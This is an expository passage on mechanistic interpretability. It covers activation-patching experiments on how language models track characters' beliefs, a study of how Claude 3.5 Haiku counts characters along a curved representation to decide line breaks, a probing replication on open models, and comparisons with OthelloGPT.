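The best evidence comes from an experiment that separates the ID from the word. In one story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the answer is coffee. In another, the characters and containers appear in reverse order, the drinks are new, and the answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. The output should be tea if the activation already contains the word, but if it contains only "first drink", the model should retrieve beer from the coffee story.

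Copying the activation at layers 34 to 52 produced the answer "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. "Beer" isn't the right answer to either story, so a general disturbance or a copied answer can't explain the result. This makes the test about as demanding as an Othello edit that creates new legal moves.

Another experiment tested whether both copies of a label come from the same place. If they do, changing the IDs at the character and container words should not change the answer, because both copies change and still match. Prakash and colleagues found that this edit switched the answer to the other drink only when they also held the activations at the drink words fixed, so that only one copy changed.

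A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. Replacing the activations at that sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced, as expected if each set holds one of two labels that must match. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being observed, but stories with two characters can't show whether it does.

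The account predicts the effect of nearly every edit at the right layers, but each experiment used only 80 stories, all written to a template and all answered correctly by the model. Most of the edits replace a whole activation, which shows where the information is but not which direction encodes it. To find the direction, Prakash and colleagues searched for directions that produce the expected answer when swapped. Like distributed alignment search, this method could find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They also didn't trace which components assign the ordering IDs.

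The same experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. With three characters, all three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none was reliable when some characters could see others.

OthelloGPT needs the board at every move and computes it each time. These stories don't reveal which question will follow, so the model stores labels and finishes the computation when the question appears. A probe for "Bob believes beer" on the drink's token might succeed without revealing that the model stores an index rather than a list of beliefs.

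### Counting characters along a curve

Researchers have traced more fully how a model tracks a simpler quantity, the number of characters in the current line. Many documents have lines of fixed width, and a model predicting such text should start a new line when the next word won't fit. But the model receives tokens of varying length, with no character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the correct count at every token.

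Their main example has a line width of 50 characters, and the current line already has 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model should therefore write "tin" on the same line but break the line before "aluminum".

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variation between the averages, so the count does not lie along one direction, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985. Ten features from a sparse dictionary, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, mark out sections of the curve.

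A curve through a few dimensions can represent 150 counts while keeping neighbouring ones distinct. A straight line would have to be very long to keep the counts far enough apart, and normalisation would undo much of that length. Giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions. The curve also allows an attention head to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break.

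The comparison is easiest to follow on a circle. In an invented example, count c lies at an angle of 2c degrees and width w at 2w degrees. The head's weights turn the count's vector by 10 degrees, or five characters, and take its dot product with the width's vector:

score = cos(2(w − c − 5)°)

The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them.

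| Count | Width | Characters left | Score on a line, c × w | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.34 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | 4,500 | −0.17 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

A half-empty row of width 100 scores higher on the line than a nearly full row of width 50, but on the circle a nearly full row of either width scores 1.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose weights do this with the real curves. These heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A single head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. The sum traces another curve as the number of remaining characters changes, and two dimensions account for 92% of its variation.

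About nine tenths of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, this boundary predicted whether a line break came next with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

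### From tokens to a line break, and back

The count can also be traced back to the input. Gurnee and colleagues split it into contributions from attention heads and found that five heads in layer 0 account for it with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers with an R² of 0.97. The output of each layer 0 head lies almost along a single direction, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. A head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones, which gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line. The head multiplies this estimate by an average token length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

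To edit the count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at the chosen count c. They made the change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where a line break came next, which suggests that the model uses them for little besides predicting line breaks.

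They also used the account to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. In the example about aluminum, the model originally gave a new line a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted that prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code. Unlike edits, which test whether the model uses a variable, this test uses ordinary input to check a consequence of the proposed mechanism.

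Gurnee and colleagues give no overall figure for how much of the model's line-breaking they can explain. They don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. They rely on labelled features for the part that predicts the next word, without describing the computation.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing part on open models. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted correctly and the best probe's R² for the character count.

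| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.491 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

The averaged activations again form ordered curves in the stronger models. But the probe scores are a poor guide to behaviour. Pythia-160m has a much higher R² than Gemma-3-4B but predicts far fewer line breaks. Because all of T-Tech's lines are 150 characters wide, the number of characters so far determines the number remaining, and a probe can't tell which of the two a model encodes. T-Tech did not edit the activations, so it is still unclear whether these models use their curves as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

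### What carries over from Othello

Direct attribution works in any transformer, because the residual stream is always a sum. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of the count into head outputs, much as others had done for the owner of an Othello square. In a large model, it is hard to know which representation to split. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching, as the Othello researchers had, and made little progress. They had probed for a single direction and for quantities that mixed the count with the line width, and they hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks.

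A dictionary of 10 million sparse features led Gurnee and colleagues to the right variables, whereas in Othello probes had done better than sparse features. They still needed labels, however. Dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with known counts.

The editing method carries over from board games to language models wherever researchers can say beforehand what the output should be. Both of the detailed traces meet this condition, because a program can count characters and a template fixes who filled which cup. Editing a representation of latitude or a historical date can show that predictions change, but researchers have no equivalent of the legal moves on an altered board to check whether the change is correct.

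None of these studies is as complete as the Othello test, where an error count near zero leaves little room for state that the researchers missed. A language model's answer may depend on variables that nobody has measured, and a direction found on one kind of text may not work on another. Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of their experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories about characters' beliefs. They found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism at similar layers. But the directions that held the ordering IDs were substantially different, whereas OthelloGPT uses the same directions for its board in every game.
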